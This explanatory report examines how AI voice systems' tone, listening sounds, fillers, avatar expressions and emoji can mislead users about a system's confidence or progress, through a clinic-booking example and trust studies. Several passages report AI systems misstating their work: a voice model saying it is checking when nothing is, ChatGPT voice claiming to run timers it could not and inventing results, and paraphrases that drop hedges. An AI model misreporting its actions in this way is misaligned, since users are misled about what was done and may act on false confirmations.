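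The interface also ruled out logprobs as a source for a confidence tag. Some language models can return these figures, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. They are an imperfect guide to whether a claim is true, since a token can have a low probability just because the same fact could be phrased in several ways, but a developer could test whether they help. EVI didn't support them because Hume wanted it to behave the same way with every company's models. The outside model could still express its confidence in words.

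A voice that responds to the user can also create a false link between tone and confidence. Suppose the patients with doubtful scans are frightened, perhaps because a nurse frowned at the image, and the others are calm. The model writes "The scan is clear" for everyone, and the voice becomes soothing whenever a patient sounds frightened. An analyst with a large set of recordings could sort the 55% cases from the 95% cases perfectly by tone. The audio carries a full bit of information about the model's confidence and the text carries none, so the simple inequality fails.

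The voice had no access to the model's confidence in this example. Fear happened to go along with doubtful scans, and the voice picked up the fear. The inequality holds again if the comparison is among patients whose speech was the same. Writing U for the user's speech, it becomes:

I(S;A|U) ≤ I(S;T|U)

Both sides are zero in the example. An analyst who pooled all the recordings might wrongly report that the voice expresses the model's doubt. Comparing frightened patients only with other frightened patients would avoid this mistake.

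Hume explains in its documentation that a high amusement score for a user's speech means people would probably hear the speech as amused, not that the user felt amused. Likewise, an amused tone in the voice that answered the user does not mean that the AI felt amused.

### One network for words and voice

With a speech-to-speech model, the audio can reveal more about the model's state than the transcript does, because that state can affect the voice directly as well as through the words. Hume AI's *Language Model* says the company's own models handle language and voice "in the same latent space", meaning the same internal set of numbers. Doubt could show as a slight hesitation before "clear", even if the sentence contained no hedge.

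Training could remove that hesitation while the network still represents the doubt. Hume, for instance, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to improve EVI 3's conversational speech. Whoever judges such outputs may prefer a fluent voice.

A developer can also override the tone. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) demonstrates this with gpt-realtime, a speech-to-speech model. The prompt tells the model to start its response very happy, change to sad midway and finish very angry, and it does. Nothing happens during the reply that would make a person sad or angry. The instruction may well change the model's internal state along with its voice, much as acting a part can affect an actor, but we can't tell from the recording whether it does. Still, a customer who concluded from the angry ending that she had annoyed the system would be mistaken, because the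 tone came from the developer's prompt.

According to the same guide, a speed setting changes only how fast the audio plays, while an instruction about pacing changes how the model composes its speech. The playback software can therefore make the delivery brisk after the model has generated the speech. OpenAI also suggests "neutral precision" for regulated fields, which would suit the scan better than warmth, though patients could still infer something from a neutral voice.

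xAI gives nearly the opposite advice for a similar product. Its *Prompting Guide*, last updated in August 2026, describes Grok Realtime as a speech-to-speech system but warns that the prompt "controls what the agent says, not the sound of the voice". xAI tells developers to drop instructions about speaking rate or switching emotions, or to rewrite them as rules about wording. The guide isn't entirely consistent, since its own sample prompts include instructions for "a calm, helpful tone" and a brief pause after questions.

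If the warning is right, a clinic that tells Grok Realtime to sound serious may get more serious words in the same voice, which could make the mismatch worse. The clinic would then have to look for the source of the tone outside the prompt. A developer can't tell from the label "speech-to-speech" which controls affect the sound, so she has to change the prompt and listen to the result.

A network can have access to a signal and make little use of it. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) presents a benchmark that Hume built from human ratings, including 48,000 ratings of speech-to-speech systems. Some of those systems received the user's audio but relied mostly on the words and made little use of tone, hesitation and emphasis. A bank's agent might treat a hesitant "yes" about a suspicious payment like a confident one. Hume sells this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest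 in finding such gaps. The result also concerns how models process users' speech, not whether the models' own voices reflect their confidence.

To test the link directly, a developer could collect questions that a speech-to-speech model gets right about 95% of the time and others it gets right about 55% of the time. She would have the model answer both sets in the same words, with the same prompt and the same recorded user's voice, and compare the pitch, pace and pauses. If a separate synthesizer receives only those words, the inequality implies that any difference is due to chance, apart from delays in the text's arrival. For a speech-to-speech model, a consistent difference would show that the tone carries information the transcript lacks, and listeners would then have to judge whether it sounds like doubt. GPT‑Live hands harder questions to a backend model, so she would need to sort those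 questions by the backend model's accuracy.

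## When one model talks and another does the thinking

Unlike a cascaded system, GPT‑Live has a voice model that chooses its own words as well as its tone, while a backend model does the work behind them. The voice model can therefore mislead a user with its words as well as its tone, for example by saying "I'm checking that" when no part of the system is checking anything.

Suppose the patient with the unclear scan phones the clinic to book the repeat, and GPT‑Live answers. One program produces the speech she hears and others handle her appointment, so she can hear that it is booked before it actually is.

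### How GPT‑Live hands over a task

A request passes through the system in four steps:

1. The patient's speech streams into the voice model continuously, and the model's own speech streams back to her.
2. If she asks for something that needs the backend, the voice model generates a special marker requesting the work. The developer's prompt describes what the backend can do and when to request it.
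3. The backend model works out what to do and asks for a tool, such as a function that looks up free appointments. The clinic's software checks permissions, runs the function and returns the result.
4. The backend's answer goes to the voice model as text, and the voice model decides how and when to say it.

The handover is asynchronous, so the voice model keeps listening and talking while the backend works. Uberti and Malkani explain that a slow tool can delay its own result but can't stall the audio. To shorten the wait, OpenAI sets up the backend model when the call begins and loads the conversation into it in advance. The voice model can fill a short gap, but Uberti and Malkani concede that it can't hide an arbitrarily slow response.

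A developer can let OpenAI run the backend or connect her own. If she connects her own, the notice that the voice model needs help contains an ID and a timestamp but not the request itself. Her software has to work out the request from transcripts, which may contain mistakes, and the notice can arrive before the patient finishes the sentence.

Neither model has all the information. The voice model receives the sound of the patient's voice but isn't given the tools, according to LiveKit, whose software connects voice models to apps. The backend has the tools but doesn't automatically receive the audio. If the patient says "Thursday, I suppose" with obvious reluctance, the backend may get only the words. If the backend is unsure which type of scan she needs, the voice model can detect this only from the text it gets back, or perhaps from a delay. A separate synthesizer has the same limit, but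 here it arises between the voice model and the backend.

The patient also can't hear which model an answer came from, because the voice is the same either way. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* (2026), in the newsletter The Batch, reports OpenAI's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, which is the kind of question the backend handles. GPT‑Live at its high reasoning setting answered 75.2% of the questions, compared with 0.7% for the previous voice mode. So it matters a great deal whether the voice model delegated a question or answered it alone. LiveKit warns that, without clear rules about when to delegate, the voice model may try to answer questions it has no information about. For the safety evaluations in its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the voice models with delegation switched on, as users get them.

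### Three kinds of update, and the paraphrase

During the call, the clinic's software can send the voice model three kinds of text, each limited to 500 tokens per message:

- Instructions change what the model does, for example by telling it to stop discussing a request. They can interrupt speech in progress.
- Silent context gives the model facts to use later without announcing them. OpenAI gives the example "Checking Thursday availability. No appointment has been booked."
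- Content to be spoken is something the patient should hear now, such as a confirmed time.

OpenAI's programming interface labels silent context "thinking", which may be confusing because the clinic's software writes this text, and it isn't a record of the model's reasoning. The label also doesn't make the text private. OpenAI warns that silent context can influence later speech and "is not a secrecy boundary".

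OpenAI trained the voice model to paraphrase the content it speaks. This makes conversation smoother, but a paraphrase can drop a hedge. Suppose the backend returns "Friday at 2:00 PM is available, but the clinic still has to confirm the scanner." If the voice model says "Friday at two looks good", the patient won't hear that the scanner is unconfirmed, even though the clinic's records will include that condition. A developer could estimate the risk by sending the same hedged message fifty times and counting how many spoken versions keep the condition.

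Length limits add to the pressure to leave things out. xAI describes a similar arrangement for its voice model, in which a stronger text model is the "thinker" and the voice model is the "responder". xAI suggests compressing the thinker's answer into two spoken sentences or fewer, with a one-sentence gist and up to three key details. A condition such as "if the scanner is free" would be lost unless it counted as a key detail.

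The clinic's software gets an acknowledgment for each update, but this confirms only that the text has reached the model's context. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, the model may respond before it has used the whole update. When an application asks for a greeting, the model may paraphrase it, add words or stay silent. The acknowledgments therefore aren't evidence that the patient heard anything.

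For a legal disclosure, OpenAI suggests instructing the model to say the exact words, then checking the audio. If the wording has to be certain, it recommends playing a recording. LiveKit says that GPT‑Live "can't speak a script word for word" and points developers who need exact wording to a cascaded system. With that older design, the clinic can approve a sentence before the synthesizer receives it, although the tone may still mislead.

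### Booking the repeat scan

Businesses already use GPT‑Live for calls like this one. OpenAI lists restaurant reservations among GPT‑Live's uses, and Yelp has added it to a service that answers reservation calls. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* uses an appointment assistant as its worked example. If the appointment were for a repeat scan, the call might go as follows.

| Stage | What the patient might hear | What is true at that point | What she might wrongly conclude |
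|---|---|---|---|
| She asks for Thursday | "Mm-hm" | Her speech is reaching the voice model | The clinic has noted her request |
| The voice model responds | "I'm checking that" | Work may or may not have started | Someone or something is checking |
| The backend finds a slot | "Thursday at two works" | The slot is free, but no booking exists | She has an appointment |
| She interrupts with "Actually, Friday instead" | Silence | Work on Thursday may still be running | Her interruption stopped it |
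| She accepts a Friday slot | "Great, I'll book that" | The booking may not have gone through | The booking has succeeded |
| The booking system confirms | "You're booked for Friday at two" | The booking exists | None, if she hears the whole sentence |

The second stage is the clearest case of the assistant describing work that may not have started. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* warns developers that a spoken promise to check something doesn't prove that the backend has begun. The marker requests the work, and the voice model can make the promise without generating the marker. A developer can detect this by searching the logs for promises with no matching request.

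Earlier versions of ChatGPT's voice mode claimed to run timers, though they had no tool for it. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, Amanda Caswell describes asking for a ten-minute timer while baking. The assistant told her it had started one, but half an hour later she had heard nothing. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year Before ChatGPT Can Start* reports that ChatGPT made up a result when a TikTok user asked it to time his mile run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a known issue" and said the voice model couldn't run a timer.

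Those failures predate GPT‑Live, so splitting the work between two models didn't cause them. The split might help, because a separate backend leaves a record of whether a task began. But the split also gives the voice model more chances to talk about work it isn't doing itself.

When the patient interrupts to change Thursday to Friday, the voice stops, but the backend may keep working on the Thursday request. OpenAI repeatedly warns developers about this. The clinic's software should record Friday as the current request, cancel any confirmation she gave for Thursday and give the request a new version number. It can then discard a late result about Thursday instead of passing it to the voice model.

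This prevents an outdated announcement but can't undo a booking. If the Thursday booking has already gone through, the patient has an appointment she thinks she avoided. The software has to look up the booking, change or cancel it, and wait for confirmation before the voice model tells her the appointment has moved.

The rule also applies to the end of a call. OpenAI points out that a spoken goodbye leaves the connection open unless the application also ends it. If a developer scripts a farewell but forgets the command to hang up, the microphone stays open after the goodbye. Philosophers use an open microphone like this as an example of a deceptive machine, though the developer may well have created it by accident.

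Sometimes the system acts before it speaks. Deepgram, another voice-agent company, offers a feature that begins preparing a reply before the system is sure that the user has finished. It holds back the audio until then, but by default it runs tool calls immediately. If the patient pauses after "Book me for Thursday" and then adds "unless Friday is free", the system could already have booked Thursday without saying so. Deepgram tells developers to make irreversible actions wait.

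At the fifth stage, the booking request might go through but the reply get lost. Retrying could then create a second appointment, and the patient could be wrongly told that the booking failed. OpenAI's sample prompt for the backend handles this well by instructing it to report the outcome as unconfirmed and not retry automatically. The voice model then has to make clear that the outcome is unconfirmed when it paraphrases the report.

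She may not hear a confirmation even when it is true. The server may finish generating speech while the phone app still has a second of audio to play. If she interrupts and the app stops playback, the voice model's context still contains the whole sentence, as LiveKit explains, and developers can't correct it. The model might later refer to "the time I gave you" when she never heard a time. For this reason, OpenAI tells developers to check the booking record and the played audio separately.

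### When "mm-hm" claims attention

OpenAI tells users that "mhmm" shows ChatGPT is following along. For GPT‑Live, there is a good case that this is usually true, because OpenAI says the model that produces the "mm-hm" is also processing the patient's words as they arrive.

Suppose a patient mentions an allergy to contrast dye, a drug that makes some scans easier to read, and hears "mm-hm". The sound suggests only that the voice model has processed the remark. The backend may not have received it, and the booking may not include it. A patient who takes the sound to mean "noted" could be wrong about something that affects her safety.

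Developers can also set how often the sounds occur. OpenAI's sample policies range from none to "very frequent", and its prompt for an encouraging coach specifies roughly eight to twelve small reactions in half a minute. Sounds made at a high rate can still be honest, just as a person told to nod more can still be listening. But the rate reflects the prompt, so users can't treat frequent sounds as a sign of closer attention. The model may process their speech just as well with the sounds turned off.

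A listening sound can also convey agreement. If the patient says "So I can eat beforehand, and then I come in at two", an "mm-hm" after "beforehand" might seem to confirm that eating is allowed. OpenAI's prompt for a fractions tutor guards against this with an instruction to keep listening cues neutral about whether the learner's answer is correct. A clinic's prompt would benefit from the same instruction.

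OpenAI's guide also includes a prompt for a friend hearing a funny story, which tells the model to begin with "a little involuntary giggle" at a slip of the tongue. A user might infer from the giggle that the model caught the slip and that it laughed because it was amused, and these inferences need separate checks. The first may be true, because the model has to detect the slip to laugh in the right place. As for the second, people trust an involuntary laugh because it is hard to fake, but a developer asked for this one, so it is poor evidence of amusement, whatever state the model may be in.

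Other products use much less processing to produce listening sounds. Inworld's *Back-channel responses* documents two ways to decide when to make one. By default, a small language model receives the words so far and some recent conversation, so it has at least processed part of what the user said. The alternative, which Inworld suggests for load tests or low-cost products, uses no language model. In its Spanish example, the system has a 30% chance of making a sound every 0.8 seconds, if other timing rules allow it, and takes the next phrase from a fixed list that includes "entiendo" ("I understand").

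That "entiendo" is close to a pure activity mismatch. The timing rules detect that the user has been speaking for long enough, but the choice of phrase doesn't depend on what she said. A developer could test this by playing the system a recording with the words scrambled. The fixed list would produce "entiendo" about as often as before, while a system that was following the speech should at least sometimes stop or ask what she meant.

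Retell AI lets developers choose the words and set a frequency from 0 to 1. The feature is off by default. When it is turned on, the agent makes a sound at 80% of the points the software identifies as suitable, unless the developer changes the frequency. Retell says the purpose is to improve "engagement of the call". That is a legitimate aim, but it differs from informing users that the system is following, and a developer who tunes the setting for engagement has no particular reason to make it accurate.

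Some users would rather have silence. The day after GPT‑Live's launch, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* relayed a user's complaint that the model couldn't stop making these sounds, although OpenAI had said the model would stay quiet if asked. This is one person's report about a new product, so it shows little about how common the problem was.

Anyone investigating such a complaint would need the recording, because a transcript could omit both the "mm-hm" about breakfast and the giggle. Uberti and Malkani explain that a brief "mm hmm" during the user's turn doesn't necessarily become a separate message in the conversation history, and LiveKit notes that GPT‑Live's audio can include laughter that the model doesn't transcribe.

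### Fillers, from Google Duplex onward

Google Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to make bookings, is a well-known early example of a machine filling pauses like a person. In May 2018, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a recording of it calling a hair salon. Duplex said "um" before giving a date, and "mm-hm" when the employee asked for a moment. She gave no sign of realizing the caller was a machine. After strong criticism, Google promised Duplex would identify itself.

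The Google engineers Yaniv Leviathan and Yossi Matias had explained in a blog post that Duplex added hesitations when it joined very different pieces of synthetic speech, or during an artificial wait, to signal that it was still processing. The team also found that adding delay could make a reply to a complicated sentence seem more natural. So some of the sounds may have accompanied real processing, while others covered a join in the audio or a pause that the designers had added. Telling the salon employee that the caller was a machine would have corrected one false impression, but she still would have had no way to tell why it said "um".

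Companies now give developers tools for filling pauses. In its guide, xAI advises them to "use preambles to mask latency" and suggests a short line such as "I'm checking that now" before every tool call. This is more honest than the word "mask" suggests, because the line is true and explains the silence if the tool call follows immediately, as xAI recommends. The line becomes false if the call never happens, so the software should pair the line with the call and correct the statement if the call fails.

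Whether a filler is true depends largely on what triggers it. Telnyx, which provides phone-based assistants, gives an example with three scripted messages. "Let me look that up for you" plays when the tool call begins, "Still working on this" after five seconds without a response, and "Almost there" after fifteen. The first is true because the lookup is starting. The second is probably true, but it would also play if the booking system had crashed. The third has no basis, because a fifteen-second wait is no evidence that the answer is near and may even be a sign that something has gone wrong.

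ElevenLabs voice agents have a similar setting, which plays a chosen phrase once per turn if the language model is slow to reply. An example in Agora's *Talking while waiting* plays a random phrase after 1.5 seconds. In Inworld's *Responsiveness (intermediate fillers)*, a small language model runs alongside the main one and supplies a phrase like "let me think" if the main one is late. The main model is probably working on the answer at that point, but the phrase comes from the small one. "Let me think" is roughly true of the system as a whole, though the delay could equally come from a slow network connection.

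The developer may not even have chosen the phrase. One Vapi customer asked how to stop an assistant from repeating "hold on a sec" and "one moment" while it ran tools, and was told that Vapi's tools can come with a default message, which the customer could change in the settings. Such a phrase appears in neither the prompt nor the language model's output.

OpenAI's guidance ties progress reports more closely to events. Its sample prompts for a coding assistant tell the voice model to report only verified results and "never invent progress". OpenAI advises developers to send a spoken update when a step finishes, a delay matters or the user has to answer a question. By sending an empty silent update in time, developers can also cancel the acknowledgment that GPT‑Live automatically gives when their own backend takes a task. Even then the model may speak on its own, so OpenAI recommends controlling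 playback directly where silence is essential.

A filler triggered by a timer can still be honest if it is limited to what the timer shows. After fifteen seconds, the clinic's line could say "The booking system hasn't answered yet" instead of "Almost there." The patient would then know that she doesn't have an appointment and could decide whether to keep waiting or ask for a person.

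## Animated faces and emoji: how they are driven and how people read conflicts

Suppose the clinic replaces its phone line with a video avatar. The patient will probably watch its face for signs of concern or relief as she hears about her scan. In many products, software sets the voice's tone from the text and then the face's expression from the voice, so the expression is a step further removed from the language model than the tone is. The model can write emoji itself, without these intermediate steps.

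### Where an avatar's expression comes from

NVIDIA's Audio2Face animates a face from acoustic features such as intonation and phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. Its emotion recognizer, Audio2Emotion, is on by default and labels the voice as angry, disgusted, fearful, joyful, sad or neutral. The recognizer processes about 1.9 seconds of speech at a time and moves forward in half-second steps, so if the voice turns grave at "but the image is poor", the face may stay somewhat cheerful for a moment.

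None of the six labels means "unsure", so a developer who wants the avatar to look uncertain about the scan has no standard label to choose. For the face model, NVIDIA recorded actors in eleven states, including cheekiness and being out of breath, but not doubt. A hesitant voice might still produce a hesitant-looking face, because the audio also shapes the movements directly. An experimental version accepts written descriptions instead of labels, and it produced an expression for "lonely", which was not among the emotions in its training.

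The default settings in NVIDIA's *Audio2Face-3D NIM Container Deployment and Configuration Guide* blend any emotion the application specifies with the one inferred from the voice, at a strength of 0.5. If the language model picked the specified emotion, it could convey its meaning through the face without relying on the voice, but a cheerful voice would still make the face look somewhat more cheerful.

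Audio2Face also animates the face when the audio is silent. NVIDIA added silent clips to the training data so that the face would settle into a suitable expression, such as closed lips or a natural smile. A patient waiting for the backend to find an appointment might see that smile and assume the search is going well.

More directly, the language model can name the expression in its reply. Open-LLM-VTuber's *Live2D Guide* describes this method in an open-source program for talking to animated characters. The model writes a tag such as "anger" in square brackets, the program looks it up in a list, and the character changes its expression. The guide's sample list maps eight emotions to only four faces. Fear and sadness share one, anger and disgust share another, and joy, smirk and surprise share a third. If the model tagged an unexpected shadow on the scan as "surprise", the patient would see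 the same face as for joy.

The expression also stays until the next tag or the end of the dialogue. If a model writes "joy" before "no clear sign of cancer" and doesn't add another tag, the character will keep smiling through the rest of the sentence. In Reallusion's character-animation software, by contrast, a sentence without a tag gets a neutral face by default, according to the company's *Triggering Emotions*. A neutral face there could mean that the model selected it, that the model omitted a tag by mistake, or that the model was never given instructions about tags.

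A tag also doesn't have to reflect anything about the answer. *Emotion System*, the documentation for another avatar program, Amica, includes a sample character prompt that instructs the model to let its emotional responses "fluctuate unpredictably" and gives it fourteen tags for doing so. That may be entertaining in a companion, but if a user tried to work out what she had said to make the avatar look jealous, there would often be no such cause.

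Tags can also get lost between programs. Synthetic Heart's *Facial Expression* documents this fault in a small open-source project. The software wrote instructions about facial tags on every turn but dropped them before they reached the language model, so the model had no information about the tags. The face still moved because a separate emotion manager was setting it, and someone watching the avatar could easily have concluded that the tags worked.

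Some avatars respond to the user's face. Tavus, which sells video agents, describes a system in which one model, Raven-0, interprets the user's expressions and surroundings while another, Phoenix-3, renders the agent's face. Like a voice that responds to the user's mood, such an avatar may look sympathetic because a patient frowned rather than because of what her scan shows. Tavus warns about a patient-facing avatar that offers reassurance when someone should be escalating the case.

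Other movements are chosen at random and don't express anything anyone meant. Animaze's *Advanced Features* describes a chat character that picks at random from a few animations of "explaining" something. Open-LLM-VTuber plays random idle motions when nothing is happening, and clicking on the character triggers a motion chosen by weighted random selection. Random blinking does little harm, but a random nod while a patient asks whether she can eat before a scan could mislead her, so a clinic should keep nods and head shakes out of the idle motions.

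### Emoji and reactions

Emoji written by the language model appear in the transcript, which makes them easier to audit than a tone of voice. They can still be a poor guide to the model's confidence, because a developer may have asked for a friendly emoji in every message. The developer could remove that instruction and compare the emoji beside the model's right and wrong answers.

A sentiment classifier, a program that labels the mood of a text, can choose the emoji instead, but its only input is the text of the finished reply. A single emoji also can't fit both the reassurance and the warning in the scan sentence. Classifiers that choose an avatar's expression from the text have the same problem.

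The interface can also add reactions on its own. A green check mark might appear whenever the app sends a booking request, though the patient will take it to mean that she has an appointment. A spoken "Great, I'll book that" creates the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is to wait for the booking record.

Animated characters such as Microsoft's Mico, and icons, raise the same question of what triggers them. In October 2026, two months after Microsoft began removing Mico from Copilot's voice conversations, *More than a mark* (Fitzpatrick, 2026) presented the company's new Copilot icon, which communicates through shape, color and motion. If an icon like that turned a warmer color while a patient was hearing her scan result, she couldn't tell whether it was responding to her voice, the words of the reply or a timer.

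| What chooses the display | On a face | As an emoji or reaction | Does the language model's meaning reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model | A "joy" tag | An emoji in the reply | Yes, within the limits of the developer's instructions and the available expressions |
| A classifier working from the reply | An expression that suits the text | A reaction attached to the message | Only what the words convey |
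| A detector working from the synthetic voice | Audio2Face's default expression | An icon that moves with the voice | Only what the voice conveys |
| A model that watches the user | A sympathetic look | A heart when the user seems sad | No, unless the product combines it with the reply |
| A timer, a click or a random choice | An idle nod | A pulsing icon | No |

### Two links that each hold 80% of the time

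When the voice is generated from the text and the face from the voice, errors can accumulate. For example, if the voice matches the mood of the text in 80% of utterances, the face matches the voice in 80%, and the two kinds of error are independent, then both matches occur in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of utterances.

The face may match the text slightly more often than that, because two errors can cancel. If there are only two moods, bright and grave, a voice that wrongly turns a grave text bright may be followed by a face that wrongly turns the bright voice grave. Out of 100 utterances:

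| Voice matches text? | Face matches voice? | Utterances | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 64 | Voice and face both suit the text |
| Yes | No | 16 | The voice suits the text and the face doesn't |
| No | Yes | 16 | Voice and face agree, and both are wrong |
| No | No | 4 | The face suits the text by accident and the voice doesn't |

The face therefore matches the text in 68 cases. With six moods and errors spread evenly among them, only one double error in five would lead back to the right mood, and the face would match in 64.8 cases. When two errors cancel out, that doesn't help the user much, since she still hears the wrong voice.

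Independence is a strong assumption, because a sarcastic or very mixed sentence might cause errors at both links. Both links would hold in 80% of cases if the errors always fell on the same utterances, and in 60% if they never coincided.

The 16 cases in which voice and face agree on the wrong mood are probably the most misleading, because people tend to treat agreement as confirmation. Voice and face agree in 80 of the 100 cases, and the voice suits the text in 64 of those. That is 80%, the same rate as for the voice alone, so agreement doesn't make the voice more likely to be right. If the face instead took its mood from the text by a separate route, also with 80% accuracy and independent errors, the two would agree in 68 cases and be right in 64 of them, or 94%. A patient can't tell by looking whether her avatar's face takes its mood from the voice or separately from the text.

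*Audio2Emotion v3.0* (2025), NVIDIA's public description of the emotion detector, lists an accuracy close to the 80% figure, at more than 80% on clean audio. NVIDIA's technical paper reports 69% for the same version on recordings of 27 people whose voices weren't in the training data, and 41% on a public collection with four emotions. At 69%, both links would hold in about 55% of utterances. This conversion is rough, because a wrong label doesn't always produce a visibly wrong face. NVIDIA uses accuracy as a stand-in for animation quality because there is no agreed way to measure that quality.

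### How much emotion survives on the face

Salehi, Amouei Sheshkal and colleagues (2025) tested what viewers can read from a face animated by Audio2Face. Their paper, *Multimodal Integration Challenges in Emotionally Expressive Child Avatars for Training Applications*, describes virtual children they built to train people who interview suspected victims of abuse. In the full system, ChatGPT writes the child's reply, a speech synthesizer reads it aloud, Audio2Face infers an emotion from the audio, and a second computer draws the face.

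In the experiment, 70 adults watched six clips in which two avatars, Amelia and Emory, expressed sadness, anger and joy. Half watched with sound and half without. They rated how strongly each avatar expressed several emotions on a five-point scale.

| Intended emotion | Amelia, with sound | Amelia, silent | Emory, with sound | Emory, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 4.11 | 4.09 | 3.63 | 3.34 |
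| Joy | 4.20 | 4.37 | 3.77 | 2.91 |
| Anger | 3.11 | 2.17 | 3.83 | 1.43 |

Viewers perceived sadness almost as well without sound, but they perceived little anger and often took the silent angry face for a sad one. The researchers had already used an exaggerated setting because the ordinary expressions were often too subtle to recognize in short clips. Even with sound, viewers rated Amelia's angry clip higher for sadness (3.71) than for anger.

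Salehi and colleagues attribute the loss of anger to the missing vocal cues. But muting the clips also removed the words, and the angry script began "It's not fair!" Viewers with sound may have recognized the anger from the words rather than the tone. A third group who read the script beneath the silent face would have helped to separate the effects of words and tone.

Average ratings of facial realism were higher without sound for every clip, but the difference was significant only for sadness. The researchers think silence helped by removing mismatches between face and voice, which were likely because both child avatars had the voices of young adult women. The two avatars' voices also came from different synthesizers, so differences between Amelia and Emory could be due to their voices, their faces or both.

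The loss of anger is more serious because trainee interviewers are supposed to learn from the child's face whether a question has upset the child. With this design, the face depends on how a synthesizer speaks the reply, so a trainee could learn to see sadness where the script specified anger.

### When the face and the voice disagree

*Exploring the Social Influence of Virtual Humans Unintentionally Conveying Conflicting Emotions* (Choudhary, Norouzi and colleagues, 2023) tested conflicts between facial and vocal emotion. Twenty-two people wore virtual reality headsets and met a life-size virtual man standing behind two boxes. He pointed at one and recommended it in a sentence such as "For this condition, I choose this box!" His face and voice could each be happy, neutral or unhappy, and the voice was a recording of a trained human speaker. The researchers also varied the size of his head,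 which made no significant difference. Each participant went through all 27 combinations twice, first rating how trustworthy he was and choosing a box, then rating how happy he seemed.

The researchers measured the influence of face and voice with partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation that a factor accounts for, excluding variation due to the other factors.

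| What participants judged | Effect of the face | Effect of the voice |
|---|---|---|
| How happy he seemed | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| How trustworthy he was | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Whether to take his advice | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that facial expressions had a stronger impact than the voice. Their main evidence is that an unhappy face with a neutral voice seemed unhappier than a neutral face with an unhappy voice. But the face and voice had nearly equal effects on the overall measure of happiness, and the voice had about twice as much effect as the face on trust and on the choice of box.

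Individual comparisons support this. Replacing a happy voice with an unhappy one significantly reduced trust when the face was happy, but replacing a happy face with an unhappy one did not significantly reduce it when the voice was happy. The second result is a reason to doubt that a clinic could fix a misleadingly cheerful voice by giving the avatar a serious face, though with only 22 participants it doesn't show that the face was irrelevant.

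The boxes gave no clues about which was better, so participants had little else to judge by than the man's mood. People with real information may rely on mood less. Repeating nearly the same sentence 27 times with different expressions each time may also have drawn attention to the expressions.

How much viewers rely on the face or the voice probably depends on how expressive each one is. Before running their study, Choudhary and colleagues expected the voice to dominate, because earlier experiments by Emily Mower and others had found a strong bias toward it. Those experiments paired a natural human voice with an animated face that had a limited range of expressions, so viewers may have relied on the voice because it was clearer. If so, better facial animation will make a face that shows the wrong emotion more influential.

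Smiles can also fail to increase trust. In 2019 Torre, Carrigan and colleagues asked 84 students and staff in Dublin to imagine that they had crashed in a desert or on the moon (*The Effect of Multimodal Emotional Expression and Agent Appearance on Trust*). Participants ranked six objects by their value for survival, heard a virtual navigation assistant argue for a different order, then ranked them again. The assistant had a smiling or neutral face and a smiling or neutral voice, in all four combinations. The researchers counted moving toward the assistant's ranking as trust.

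Expression made no significant difference across the whole ranking. The researchers then analyzed the objects separately and found an effect for the one that participants had originally placed fourth. Participants moved it an average of 1.81 places toward the assistant's choice when both face and voice were neutral, compared with 1.07 to 1.12 places in the other conditions. This is weak evidence, because the assistant moved four objects in its ranking and a standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, and this one was 0.016.

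Participants' comments help explain why a smile might backfire. One participant thought the overall tone didn't suit an emergency. Another, whose assistant had a neutral face and a smiling voice, couldn't decide whether it was deceitful or just ignorant. Results from an earlier version of the experiment, run in a museum, had favored a smiling face with a neutral voice. Torre and colleagues suggest that visitors there felt less immersed in the danger.

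A happy voice helped in the box experiment, where the task was a guess between two boxes, but a neutral manner did at least as well in a survival task. A general rule such as "happy avatars earn more trust" therefore seems unreliable. News about a scan is closer to the survival task, though neither experiment involved medical results.

### When the face contradicts the words

Patients may notice a conflict between face and words more readily than one between face and voice. *Assessing the integration of social information using AI-generated videos* (Compensis, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 47 people watched short videos of AI-generated speakers. The speaker's expression suited the sentence in some videos, as when a worried-looking woman said she had received a bad grade, and conflicted with it in others, as when she said she had passed the exam. Participants rated each utterance's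 plausibility on a slider from 0 to 100.

Average plausibility was 83.4 when the face suited the words, 43.5 when it didn't, and 3.3 for sentences that made no sense, such as one about frying sand. Participants evidently found the mismatched speakers odd but not absurd, and Compensis suggests that people can often explain such a conflict, for example as irony. Ratings of the mismatched faces varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29.3 points, so some viewers must have found particular mismatches quite believable.

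The participants were mostly students, only two were men, and each saw just 16 videos in which the face expressed an emotion. The study also didn't measure which signal people believed. Someone who rates "I passed the exam" as implausible might think the speaker failed, that she passed but is worried about something else, or that the video is badly made. A patient who sees a smiling avatar report a bad scan result could similarly dismiss the smile or decide that the problem can't be serious.

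A cheerful emoji beside a worrying sentence creates a similar conflict, but readers may take it as politeness or a joke, so we can't safely assume they would respond as they do to a face. The clinic could ask each volunteer to imagine receiving one version of the scan message, with a smiling emoji, a worried one or none. It should then ask how serious the result is and whether they need another scan. Asking only whether the message seems plausible would miss volunteers who find it natural but conclude that they can skip the appointment.

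## What listeners infer from tone and how it changes their trust

People judge how sure a speaker is partly from pace, pauses and pitch, and they do the same with synthetic voices. A patient who hears "the scan is clear" spoken quickly and firmly will probably think the system is sure. Experiments give much less consistent results on whether she will then trust it more or act differently, and they show very little about whether a voice can help her notice when the system is wrong.

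### What makes a voice sound sure

Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022), in *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, varied the use of "uh", pitch and speed separately. A speech synthesizer read eight sentences, such as "I think that's the more accurate version", with no "uh", an "uh" at the start or an "uh" in the middle. It read each version at every combination of three pitches and three speeds, which made 216 recordings. The researchers analyzed ratings from 34 listeners, who moved a slider between "very hesitant" and "very confident".

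The recordings sounded most confident when they were fast, low-pitched and free of fillers, and least confident when they were slow and high-pitched with an "uh" in the middle. The "uh" had by far the largest effect, and the effects of speed and pitch mostly added to it. Listeners heard a difference even though the fast recordings had less than a fifth more syllables per second than the slow ones.

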